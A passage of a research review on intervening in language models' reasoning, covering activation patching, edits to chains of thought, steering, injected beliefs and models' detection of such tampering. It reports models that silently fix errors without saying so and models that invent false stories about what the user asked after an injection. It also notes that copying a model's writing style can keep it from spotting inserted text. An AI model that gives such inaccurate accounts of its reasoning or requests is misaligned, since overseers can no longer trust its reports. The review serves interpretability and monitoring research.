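Measuring how much each step influences the later ones should show whether later steps can bypass a changed step. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* set one of six steps to zero, recomputed the later ones, and measured at each later step how much the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens had shifted. In models that write out their reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence on arithmetic problems ran between neighbouring steps. Much more of the influence skipped steps in models that reason in hidden vectors, and in Coconut models it often went straight from an early step to the last one.

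Zeroing one hidden step also left most answers unchanged. It changed around 10–20% of arithmetic answers, or somewhat more, in the more sensitive models, and mostly less than 10% of answers to common-sense questions.

A jump on the map doesn't prove there is a direct route. The measurement includes influence that passes through intermediate steps, and it detects a change only when the answer's probability changes. If every step carried forward a value that only the last step used, the map would also show a jump from the first step to the last. To test for a direct route, an experimenter would have to restore the intermediate steps to their undisturbed states and check whether the influence remains.

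The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. For written steps, the team used the last layer's state at the step's final token. Later positions in a standard transformer never attend to that layer's output, so a change there can spread only through the next token, whereas hidden-vector models feed the same state back in as input. The paper acknowledges that replacing a state with zeros may push the model off its normal distribution.

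### When the task itself erases the change

After a value is changed, a correct algorithm can sometimes reach its original answer without recomputing that value. Liang and Pan's task uses arithmetic modulo 50. Suppose $s_2$ is 3 and $x_3$ is 2, so the answer is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. If a swap changes $s_2$ to 28, the result is 57, which is also 7 modulo 50. A model that used the new value correctly would therefore give the same answer as one that ignored it.

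Different values of $s_{t-1}$ lead to the same $s_t$ whenever the multiplier shares a factor with the modulus. If $d$ is their greatest common divisor, then $d$ different values of $s_{t-1}$ lead to each possible value of $s_t$. Of the multipliers from 1 to 49, only 20 share no factor with 50, so about 59% of random steps merge some values. Over a long computation, most swaps could disappear. With a prime modulus such as 41, every step keeps all values distinct, so no change is lost.

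Liang and Pan used this property to explain what their models learn. For problems with four or more steps and a modulus of 50, only the last one or two intermediate values could be read from the hidden vectors. Those values are often enough, because the task has already discarded much of the earlier information. With prime moduli, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate value could not be read.

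Adding the same number to two different totals never makes them equal, so the running total doesn't have this problem. For other algorithms, experimenters should run the high-level model first and keep only the swaps that change its result at the step they score.

### Present in the context but no longer usable

Later steps need an intact copy of the earlier information to recompute a changed value, but a copy isn't always sufficient. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studies looped transformers, which run the same few layers repeatedly before they answer. In its main task, the model gets a starting entity and a list of relations to follow through a knowledge graph, such as from a person to an employer to a city. The lists used in training had up to 11 relations.

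In one design, the current entity moves along the list of relations as the loops proceed. The researchers took 64 problems with 14 relations and replaced the state at the fifth position with one from a run that had the same relations but a different starting entity. The model's sixth entity then matched the swapped-in state's prediction in 90.6% of cases, and its final answer did in 73.4%. The states at the first four positions still came from the original run, so an intact entity was only one relation back, but the model seldom used it. Some of the drop from 90.6% to 73.4% may be ordinary error, since these problems are longer than any in training.

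Another design shows why a model might not go back to the input. In this design, the model keeps the current entity at a fixed position and selects the relations one after another. Liang and colleagues found that the state of a relation token changes from "live" to "consumed" once the model has used it. When the 14th relation's turn came, they replaced its state with the one it would have two loops later. The model then got the next entity right in only 9.4% of cases, although the relation was still in the input. They then added a fixed vector, the average difference between live and consumed states, which they had estimated at earlier positions. Accuracy returned to 93.8%, the same as without the patch. Adding a random vector of the same length left accuracy at 9.4%.

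So a relation can be in the context even though the next step can't use it. This may partly explain why the team found little self-correction in these models, where local errors persisted and accumulated. Language models that write their reasoning differ from small looped networks in many ways, and nobody has shown that they mark used information like this. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model will recompute a value just because its inputs are still visible.

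### A patch that makes the model reason again

Recomputation can also make a patch look more successful than it is. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (April 2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B worked through 1,319 school-level maths problems step by step. The researchers then gave each model each problem again, with an instruction to state only the answer. They replaced the state at the last position of this prompt with the state from one token of the written reasoning and let the model continue.

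| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when asked for the answer only | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Correct when reasoning step by step | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success rate of single patches, by layer | 18.2–32.7% | 24.4–35.3% |

The figures above 99% are less impressive than they look because the team tried every token of the reasoning at about half of the layers. For a 100-token solution in a 32-layer model, that is roughly 1,600 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. Real attempts on the same problem aren't independent, but the success rates of single patches are still much more informative.

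Those rates are still well above the accuracy without a patch. The paper concludes that single states contain enough information to solve the problem. But the models' output after a patch ranged from a bare number to a complete new solution. If the model writes a complete solution, the patch may only have cancelled the instruction to skip the reasoning. The two runs differ in this instruction, and a model that reasons step by step solves most of these problems without a patch.

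Several of the paper's results suggest that the model computes the answer after the patch instead of reading it from the patched state. In Llama, states from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter, where the answer should be closest to complete. Verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the results of calculations. Patches from words more often led to successful written reasoning, while patches from numbers and operators tended to produce short answers that were rarely right. Early patches also needed room for a longer continuation, which shouldn't be necessary if the state already held the answer.

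As a control, the team replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length. The model still got the right answer in 20.7% of these cases. A random vector can't contain the solution, so some successes don't depend on information from the reasoning. The model may have been able to solve a few of these problems without any patch. The other 79% show that the content of the state matters, but that content could be a signal to write out the steps rather than part of the solution.

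The same doubt applies to the paper's finding that patches can recover the right answer from reasoning that went wrong. The hidden states may already have contained the correct solution, or the model may have started again from the problem and avoided the mistake, which is more likely with so many attempts.

A proper interchange intervention would test whether the patched state carries the answer or only triggers the model to compute it, by taking the state from a problem with the same wording but different numbers. If the state came from the same problem, the carried and newly computed answers would be identical. If the patched model gives the answer to the other problem, the state carried it. If the model writes out new reasoning and solves the problem in its own prompt, the patch only triggered the computation.

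## How well do models recover from edits to their written reasoning?

An experimenter can also change an intermediate value by editing the text where the model wrote it. When Zhu and colleagues did this to a small model trained on one fixed format, it usually went on calculating with the changed number. Reasoning models, which learn to write out long working before they answer, often get back to the right answer instead. They sometimes point out the error first, but not always.

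### Inserting a mistake and regenerating the rest

In an early version of the test, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023) examined whether a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, determines its answer or is written to fit an answer the model would have given anyway. They replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a mistaken version, discarded everything after it, let the model write the rest and asked for the final answer. In their example, the edited line gives 5! as 100 instead of 120, and the model then answers 100. They counted an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning did not determine it. By their measures, larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks.

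The answer may also stay the same because the model corrects the mistake in the rest of the reasoning, which it writes itself. If larger models are better at correcting mistakes, their answers would change less often than those of smaller models, even if both relied on their reasoning equally.

In the earlier example of the list 5, 4, 3, 6, 2, an experimenter might change the third written total from 12 to 13. The model may be unaffected because it adds up the list again and writes 18 and 20. It may correct itself by writing 19, then checking the list and ending on 20. Or it may notice the error without correcting it, writing that 13 looks odd but continuing with 19 and 21. As with a patch, a score based on the final answer doesn't distinguish the first two runs. It also doesn't show that the model noticed the edit in the third run.

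### Seven kinds of edit at five positions

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata edited the reasoning of nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each model's reasoning at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, applied one of seven edits, and sampled eight continuations from the same model. They used 600 maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations ended with the right answer.

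The table lists the edits and the median change in length across the nine models. The last two columns come from a separate test on the logic problems and show the gain in robustness, in percentage points, when the team added the word "Wait" straight after the edit.

| Edit | Change in length of reasoning | Gain from "Wait", edit at 10% | Gain from "Wait", edit at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct next step written by another model | +6% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
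| Paraphrase of all the reasoning so far | −37% | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Random characters, a third of the step | +18% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Wrong next step | +16% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| False mathematical fact | +20% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Opening sentence of unrelated reasoning | +35% | 20.5 | 6.7 |

Most models recovered almost perfectly from most edits. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered least often. In maths, paraphrasing generally led to the lowest scores. In science and logic, random characters and Wikipedia text did the most harm.

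The team also inserted up to five wrong steps into the models' reasoning on the logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The eight larger models were right in 94% to almost 100% of runs after one wrong step, and in 85–99% after five. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63% to 46%.

Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the text. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued the smallest model's edited reasoning, compared with 65.3% for the smallest model itself. The smallest model did only slightly better, at 67.1%, when it continued QwQ-32B's edited reasoning.

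These rates apply to easy problems, because the team kept only those that all nine models had already solved. If a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve a problem, one with 32 billion can probably solve it again after an edit disrupts its reasoning. It might not recover on a problem near the limit of its ability.

The selection of problems can also make edits look more harmful than they are. The team appears to have chosen the problems using one answer per model, so a weak model may have got some right by luck and would then fail some of those on a second attempt even without an edit. Continuing the same runs from the same cuts without edits would measure this effect, but Akarlar's study lacks that control.

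Models also wrote more text to recover. The Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled the length of the reasoning in six of the nine models, not counting the paragraph itself. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote far more after every kind of edit, including 404% more after a correct step, so the main cause there was probably the interruption itself rather than the content of the edit.

### What doubt and paraphrase do

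Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to find sentences suggesting that the earlier reasoning contained something wrong or irrelevant. Such doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in unedited reasoning. It rose sharply after most edits and returned to the usual level within about five sentences. Even a correct step could trigger doubt. In one example, a model responded to another model's step with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. Doubt is therefore a response to unfamiliar text as well as to errors.

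The team concludes that doubt is an important means of recovery, but runs that ended with the right answer contained only slightly more doubt than runs that didn't. Adding "Wait" is a more direct test. It helped a lot when the model had started on an unrelated topic. After a wrong step, it helped by less than one percentage point at every position, perhaps because most models already recovered from wrong steps without it.

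The paraphrase instead reduced doubt, which appeared in only 6.8% of sentences in the rewritten reasoning. The models kept this more confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences in their continuations. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that the models then stop too early and check too little. This is plausible, but the paraphrase also differs from the other edits in ways that could explain the lower accuracy. It rewrites everything up to the cut, while the others affect a single step. A language-model judge also rated only 93% of the maths paraphrases equivalent to the original, so some had lost or changed part of the argument. "Wait" helped by only 0.2 to 3.0 points, and it might have helped more if missing doubt were the whole problem.

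The paraphrase also shortened the reasoning by 22% to 62% in seven models, but more than tripled its length in the other two.

The paraphrase also left clear traces inside the models. A linear probe could distinguish paraphrased from untouched reasoning with up to 99.6% accuracy, higher than for most other edits. An edit can therefore put the model in an unusual state even when it preserves almost all of the text's meaning. Experimenters who paraphrase a step as a neutral control should check that it is neutral.

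### Reasoning borrowed from another question

Models recovered less often when the inserted text was longer. Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open-weight models. They cut each model's reasoning at one of five points, from the very start to 80% of its length, and inserted the first fifth of its own reasoning about a different question. A model that simply continued the inserted text would answer the wrong question.

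On questions that every model had solved in eight out of eight attempts, average recovery was 74.9% in maths and 59.1% in coding. Chance failures should be rare on such questions, so the insertion probably caused most of the failures. Li and Goyal also chose questions separately for each model, requiring only that the model had solved them. Recovery in maths was then lower for every model, which supports the suspicion that testing on problems every model can solve overstates recovery.

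Recovery rates differed widely between models and did not follow their ability. Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4% of the shared maths cases. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best maths scores of the 15 models when nothing was inserted, recovered in only 33.4%, and LIMO-32B in 29.3%. Larger models were therefore not generally more robust to this kind of edit, unlike in von Recum and colleagues' study.

Insertions at the start of the reasoning reduced recovery the most, even though models usually just restate the question there. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original reasoning, average recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B, which stayed below 60%. The restatement added no information, since the question was already in the prompt, but it may have helped by putting the question inside the reasoning, where the model could return to it.

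Training also affects recovery. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct solutions written by three teacher models. The models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered less often than the others, even though they did about equally well on ordinary maths problems. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own attempts reach the right answer, raised their recovery rate by 15 to 29 percentage points. Two models that calculate in the same way could therefore give different results in an intervention test.

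### Wrong in the reasoning, right in the answer

In the studies so far, the final answer shows whether a model recovered but not where it did so. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer separately. It tested Qwen3-4B and three "R1" models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote a short opening to the reasoning that ended in an arithmetic error. The tested model then continued the reasoning to its conclusion and wrote a final answer.

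In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner uses 3 and then 4 of them, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted opening adds 3 and 4 to get 6. The 32-billion-parameter model subtracted 6 from 16 and concluded that she earns $20. In its final answer, it then wrote that 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct result, $18, without mentioning the change.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the R1 models did this in 55–78% of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. On harder competition problems, the silent pattern appeared in 41–59% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected itself within the reasoning more often, in 42.7% of the school problems and 81.9% of the competition problems.

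The table shows how often a wrong conclusion in the reasoning preceded a right answer on GSM8K, under several conditions.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error inserted | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Error inserted | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| Error inserted, reasoning ended immediately | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Error inserted, question removed before the answer | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
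| Error inserted, answer must start "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| Error inserted, newly written problems | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |

Phan and colleagues attribute the right answers to a hidden ability to detect errors. The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the problems were newly written. They also reject the idea that the models ignore their reasoning and solve the problem again, because the effect persisted without the question.

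That test does not rule out a simpler explanation, that the models may have recomputed the answer from numbers the edit left intact, without detecting the error. In the published example, the reasoning still contained the 16, the 3 and the 4 after the question was removed, so a model writing a new worked solution could add 3 and 4 again and get 7. The results for reasoning that ended immediately fit this explanation, since the models did at least as well without continuing the reasoning as when they finished it.

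Evidence from the models' hidden states is harder to interpret. Phan and colleagues trained a linear probe on hidden states averaged over the final answer's tokens to tell silently recovered runs from ordinary ones. It separated them almost perfectly, but the two kinds of run also have different reasoning in their context. The probe also labelled as recovered 64–68% of the runs that never recovered from an inserted error. Phan and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from a random classifier, but ordinary runs are a more relevant comparison. The probe almost never labels those as recovered, so much of what it detects is probably the faulty reasoning itself.

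A second probe compared recovered with unrecovered runs, all containing an inserted error. On GSM8K, it ranked a recovered run above an unrecovered one 89–99% of the time, which shows that the states differ in a way linked to recovery. But if the states were again taken from the answer, the recovered runs already contained a figure that contradicted the reasoning, and the probe may have detected that contradiction after the model had recovered.

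The steering results are stronger evidence because they test cause and effect. The team added a vector, the average difference between recovered and ordinary runs, to the hidden states at one layer. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting the vector reduced it to just over 50%. Adding the vector also made the models slightly better at finding errors in other solutions when asked. It therefore affects how models handle errors in general, but this doesn't show that they detect an error before silently correcting it.

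Whatever the mechanism, the model in the egg example did correct itself late in the run. The next steps of its reasoning used the changed sum, as a step-by-step explanation predicts, and only the final answer was inconsistent with it.

### Do models notice when nobody asks?

Models seldom mention an edit unless asked. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four large open models altered reasoning without a warning, and the models didn't comment on it. The team then told the models that someone might have changed their reasoning and asked them to answer yes or no. Half of the cases were altered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was usually only modestly above that, and often not significantly so, even when the team had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's.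 The models spotted changes in other models' reasoning about as well as in their own.

The models mostly noticed text that was obviously out of place. In a further test, Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of change had been made and asked where it was. On one set of questions, the models found an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5–89.5% of cases, but found a deleted or paraphrased step in less than 10%.

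In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), 19 open-weight models answered simple factual questions while a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word such as "scarf". The models weren't asked about the edit, but between 1% and 46% of replies, depending on the model, remarked that a word was out of place. Between 12% and 48% still gave the right answer, and 62–97% became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. A single reply could fall into all three categories. No more than 1.3% of any model's replies said that a word had been substituted. Some models invented another cause, such as a typo in the question or a mistake of their own.

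All 19 models became less certain about the tokens that followed a swap, but the models whose uncertainty rose most weren't the ones that remarked on the swaps most. A strange word makes the next words harder to predict for any language model, so the rise in uncertainty isn't evidence that a model recognised the tampering. The high rate of derailment is also weak evidence about the effect of a single edit, because the swaps kept recurring.

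Asking a model directly whether it has been disturbed creates a different problem, since a disturbance can make it more likely to say yes to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found this in Llama-3.1-8B after adding vectors to its activations. Suppose a model normally says yes to 20% of questions, and to 60% when disturbed, regardless of their content. Asked whether it has been disturbed, it will be right in 60% of the disturbed runs and 80% of the others. If half the runs are disturbed, this bias alone gives it 70% accuracy.

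If the disturbance itself biases the model toward answering yes, using equal numbers of altered and unaltered cases doesn't remove that bias. Experimenters can check for it by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. They can also ask the model where the change is. Hahami and colleagues found real sensitivity on such a task. With up to 88% accuracy, the model identified which of ten sentences had a vector added to its activations. Their experiments changed activations, and nobody has shown that editing text produces the same bias.

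### Noticing an edit without undoing it

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured separately whether a model noticed inserted text and whether it returned to its original preference. They used harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, on which the model gave the same preference across seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn of the conversation. After the model continued, they asked it whether someone else had written any of its previous text.

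Across models and conditions, the ability to detect the insertion was almost uncorrelated with the tendency to return to the original preference (r = 0.08). The reported totals for insertions into Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning imply roughly the following split.

| | Returned to its own preference | Followed the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the text as inserted | 24% | 11% |
| Did not identify it | 25% | 40% |

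In about half of the runs that recovered, the model did not identify the insertion. When the insertion was in the answer itself, the model identified the text but followed it anyway in 28% of cases, and recovered without identifying it in 12%.

Detection rates depend heavily on how the model is asked. Opus 4.5 identified 35% of the insertions into its reasoning when it had to answer at once, and 95% under the strongest prompting tested. It never mistook untouched text for an insertion in the basic version of the test, but advance warnings led to more false alarms. In a separate test with altered conversations, Wang and colleagues told 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever pointed out the foreign text without being asked, and they did so rarely.

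Whether models noticed an edit and whether they returned to their original preference also depended on different features of the text. When another model rewrote the inserted reasoning in its own style, Anthropic's models identified the insertion much more often but returned to their preference about as often as before. Whether they returned depended mainly on whether the inserted text argued against that preference. Imitating a model's style may therefore keep it from flagging an edit, but the model may still return to its original preference.

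## What happens when the disturbance is inside the network and stays on?

Steering can add the same vector to a model's activations at every token it generates, so any recovery has to happen while the disturbance continues. A text edit, by contrast, is made once and leaves the model's computation intact. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that one large model sometimes recovers while it is still being steered.

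### Pushing an answer off topic

The team asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability or organise a closet. At every generated token, they added the direction of one sparse-autoencoder feature to the residual stream at one layer:

$$A_\ell \leftarrow A_\ell + b\,W_D[k,:]$$

$A_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$, $W_D[k,:]$ is the direction for feature $k$, and $b$ is the strength. The researchers chose concrete features unrelated to the question and set $b$ separately for each, aiming for an average first-attempt score of about 30 out of 100. A judge model divided each answer into attempts, counting a new one only where the answer explicitly started over, for example with "Wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt for relevance.

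In one run, the team asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while steering it towards "body positions". Its first attempt was about standing, sitting and lying, and scored 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, which scored 75 but still mentioned Snell's law from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered runs. The restart improved the score about half the time, which is 3.8% of all runs. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved this way in fewer than 1% of runs, but size may not be the cause because they also differ from the large model in training and architecture. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with vectors made from Wikipedia article titles gave a similar rate of improvement (3.6%), so the effect doesn't depend on autoencoder features.

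There were no restarts in 7,892 runs without steering, so steering causes the restarts. This control doesn't show that the model senses the steering, because unsteered answers scored about 91 on average and left the model little to correct.

Restarts were most common at intermediate strengths. Weak steering left the answer on topic, and strong steering made it repetitive or incoherent. The success rate peaked at 1.0%, at a strength slightly below the calibrated one. Each of the ten strengths had only about 226 runs, so the peak represents about two successes, too few to locate it precisely.

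### Does the model react to the steering or to its own text?

A model might restart because it detects something unusual in its activations, or because it reads its own answer and sees that it is off topic. McKenzie and colleagues separated the two by removing the steering and keeping the text:

1. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of a steered, off-topic answer.
2. They inserted this text as the start of the answer in a new run without steering.
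3. They let the model continue and scored the result in the same way.

The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of runs, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. In comparable runs with steering on, the model restarted only 2–3% of the time, and about 50% of the restarts improved the answer. (The steered rate is below 7.4% because the comparison left out questions on which the model had corrected itself early.) The off-topic text alone can therefore cause a restart, and continued steering makes a successful one less likely.

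This doesn't rule out that an internal signal also contributes in steered runs. The opposite test would be to steer the model while forcing on-topic text, then check whether it still tries to correct itself.

### What keeps the new answer on topic

Once the model has restarted, the new on-topic text might be enough to keep it on topic, because language models tend to continue what they have just written. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 runs in which Llama-3.3-70B had corrected itself. They kept the steering on and scored the text's relevance in three conditions.

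| Condition | Mean relevance |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with no inserted text | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of on-topic text from an unsteered run, as long as the corrected answer | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text raised the score by about 22 points, and the natural correction raised it by about 46. The team concludes that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or from internal processes that counteract the steering.

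The gap could also come from how the team chose the runs. They count a restart as an episode of resistance only if it improved the score. If all 447 runs met that definition, the third condition includes only successful restarts, while the second includes every continuation. In the main experiment, about half of the restarts failed. If failed restarts scored 8.7, like the runs in the first condition, the average over all restarts would be about 32, close to the 30.4 for inserted text. Selection could therefore account for most of the gap, though this is only a rough estimate.

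The inserted text was also as long as the whole corrected answer, so the model may have finished answering before scoring began and had little relevant left to add. A fairer test would keep the steering on and sample new continuations from just after every restart phrase, including those that didn't lead to a correction.

### Recoveries without a restart

The judge counts only explicit restarts, so it misses any answer that returns to the question without comment. Such recoveries could be common. When researchers inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of R1 models, the models often corrected them in the final answer but seldom mentioned doing so. The low rates in the four smaller models therefore don't show that those models can't recover.

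McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure silent recovery with a second judge, which looked for any shift from off-topic to on-topic text. A person then rated 40 of the same answers without seeing the judge's ratings. Answers that the judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery got an average of 3.3 from the person. Some of these answers had never left the topic. The team therefore didn't use this judge for its main results, and the rate of silent recovery remains unknown.

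### Removing 26 features

The team also looked for features inside Llama-3.3-70B that contribute to restarts. They paired each question with either its own answer or the answer to another question, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting random features with similar activity to zero didn't reduce either rate.

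With nearly 4,900 runs in each condition, the reduction is probably real, but about three quarters of the restarts remained. A check on 20 new questions is much weaker evidence, because removing all 26 features reduced successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three runs.

Calling the 26 features off-topic detectors would also be wrong, because some were more active on matched answers than on mismatched ones, and removing only those reduced restarts about as much as removing the others. The test with inserted openings suggests that even the features that respond to off-topic answers may be responding to the text.

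### An injected request that the model defends

In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026), six reasoning models almost never recovered from a disturbance inside the network. They were four R1 models, QwQ-32B and Nemotron-7B, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one case, the prompt asked for a haiku about a cellphone, and Ou added activations from a prompt that asked for a haiku about a quark.

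To get these activations, Ou recorded the residual stream at the last positions of the quark prompt, just before the model would begin to answer. Ou then removed a component shared across prompts and added the rest to the same positions of the cellphone prompt:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_t^{(\ell)} + (I-\Pi_S)\,\psi_{\text{quark}}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\psi_{\text{quark}}^{(\ell)}$ is the average recorded state at layer $\ell$, and $\Pi_S$ projects onto the shared component. Ou did this over a range of layers, but only while the model processed the prompt. After that, the disturbance persisted only through the cached states and the text the model wrote.

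The models reasoned about quarks from the start. When they had to repeat the request word for word, they gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 model-topic combinations. In the four models whose final haikus Ou could score, 95 of 96 were about the injected topic.

Ou then added warnings to the prompt. The table shows the haikus from those four models, with 96 runs for each warning.

| Warning in the prompt | Injected topic only | Both topics | Requested topic only | Neither |
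|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| "Something is off" | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Reread the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| Names the requested topic | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |

Some models explained the conflict by inventing something the user had done. In one run, the user had asked only about a quark and Ou had injected "antibiotic". The model reasoned that the user had first asked about a quark and then corrected this to antibiotics. Such stories appeared in 29% of 72 warned runs of the 7-billion-parameter R1-Qwen model, and were most common (46%) when the warning named the requested topic. In the other 71%, the model asserted the injected topic without inventing a story. A person and a model judge agreed on 21 of 24 cases, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

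Ou also ran several controls, mostly on the same small model:

- **Another concept.** With the matching injection, the model gave words for the injected topic an average probability of 0.84 while writing the answer. With a different concept injected, the figure was 0.05, so the effect depends on the content of the vector.
- **Ordinary steering.** Ou added a standard concept vector throughout generation. The model either kept the requested topic or fell into repetition, and never wrote a coherent haiku on the injected topic.
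- **A written request.** Ou put the other topic into the prompt as plain text, followed by a warning that named the original one. The model followed the warning in 6 of 8 cases.

From the last control, Ou concludes that an injected belief overrides a written warning, which overrides a written request. But the order of the prompt may explain part of this. In the written version, the warning came after the request it corrected. In the injected versions, the altered positions were at or after the warning, so the injection was always the more recent signal. In a small follow-up with injected instructions, such as "write in French only", a correction in the next turn restored the right output if it named the true request, but a vague challenge did not. The model still described the correction as the user changing their mind.

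After an injection, the requested topic was still available to the model, and when answering, the 7-billion-parameter model attended to it two to three times as much as in an undisturbed run. Blocking this attention made the model lose the topic in an undisturbed run but made no difference after an injection. As with the "consumed" relations in looped transformers, information can remain in the context without affecting what the model does next.

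Ou's intervention also resembles an interchange intervention on the request. If the high-level model has a variable for the requested topic, setting it to "quark" should produce reasoning and a haiku about quarks, and it did. Viewed this way, the swap succeeded and lasted for a whole rollout. The invented stories are a side effect that a score based on the haiku's topic would miss. The patched run also contained false statements about the prompt, which would not be expected in a run with a real request for a quark haiku.

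### What decides between resistance and rationalization

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, open recovery happened in fewer than 5% of runs. McKenzie and colleagues studied those rare runs, while Ou mainly studied the typical runs without open recovery. The experiments also used different models, tasks and vectors, so we can't attribute the different behaviour to any one of these factors.

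Still, Ou offers a plausible explanation. A model can recognise an off-topic answer only by comparing it with the request. In the steering experiment, the question still reads the same, so an answer about body positions clearly doesn't fit it. Ou's injection changes how the model represents the request, so a haiku about quarks seems to fit. If a warning then mentions cellphones, the model has two conflicting signals about the request, and both would make sense if the user had changed their mind.

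The best evidence for this explanation comes from injecting the same concept into the same model at different places. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked models which word came to mind when they read a sentence, but put a random word, such as "bread", in the model's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason. Injecting an unrelated concept before the reply had less of this effect. Injecting bread after the reply didn't have it, so the rationalization depended on altering the states from before the reply.

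In the running-total example, how the run ends could therefore depend on where the patch is applied. If the experimenter changes the total at step 3 to 20, the list 5, 4, 3 still contradicts it, and the model can detect the mistake in its own text. If the patch also changes how later steps represent the list, the model may treat 20 as correct and may even misquote the list to match. Testing this would require applying both kinds of patch to the same model and asking it to repeat the list afterwards.

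### Noticing an injection does not stop it

A model that could detect a changed activation directly might resist it before a mistake appears in its text. Lindsey told models that someone might have injected a thought and asked whether they noticed one. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, then named it correctly, in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In some other trials, it denied any injection, wrote the injected word by accident and then reported it. This late detection relies on the text, as most restarts under steering seem to.

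Later studies disagree about how much models can detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the effect in two large open models, but the models mostly detected that something had happened without identifying what. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone. Four open models often wrongly reported injections in these trials, so they may have been reacting to anything unusual. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found that none of eight open models could tell better than chance whether their computation had been altered, although the necessary information was present inside them.

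Reliably detecting an injected vector doesn't make a model resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors, and the best detected 95.5% of them without false alarms. They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The fine-tuned versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals, partly because strong steering often made the originals incoherent while the fine-tuned models stayed fluent. But if detection had protected the fine-tuned models, they should have given the wrong answer less often.

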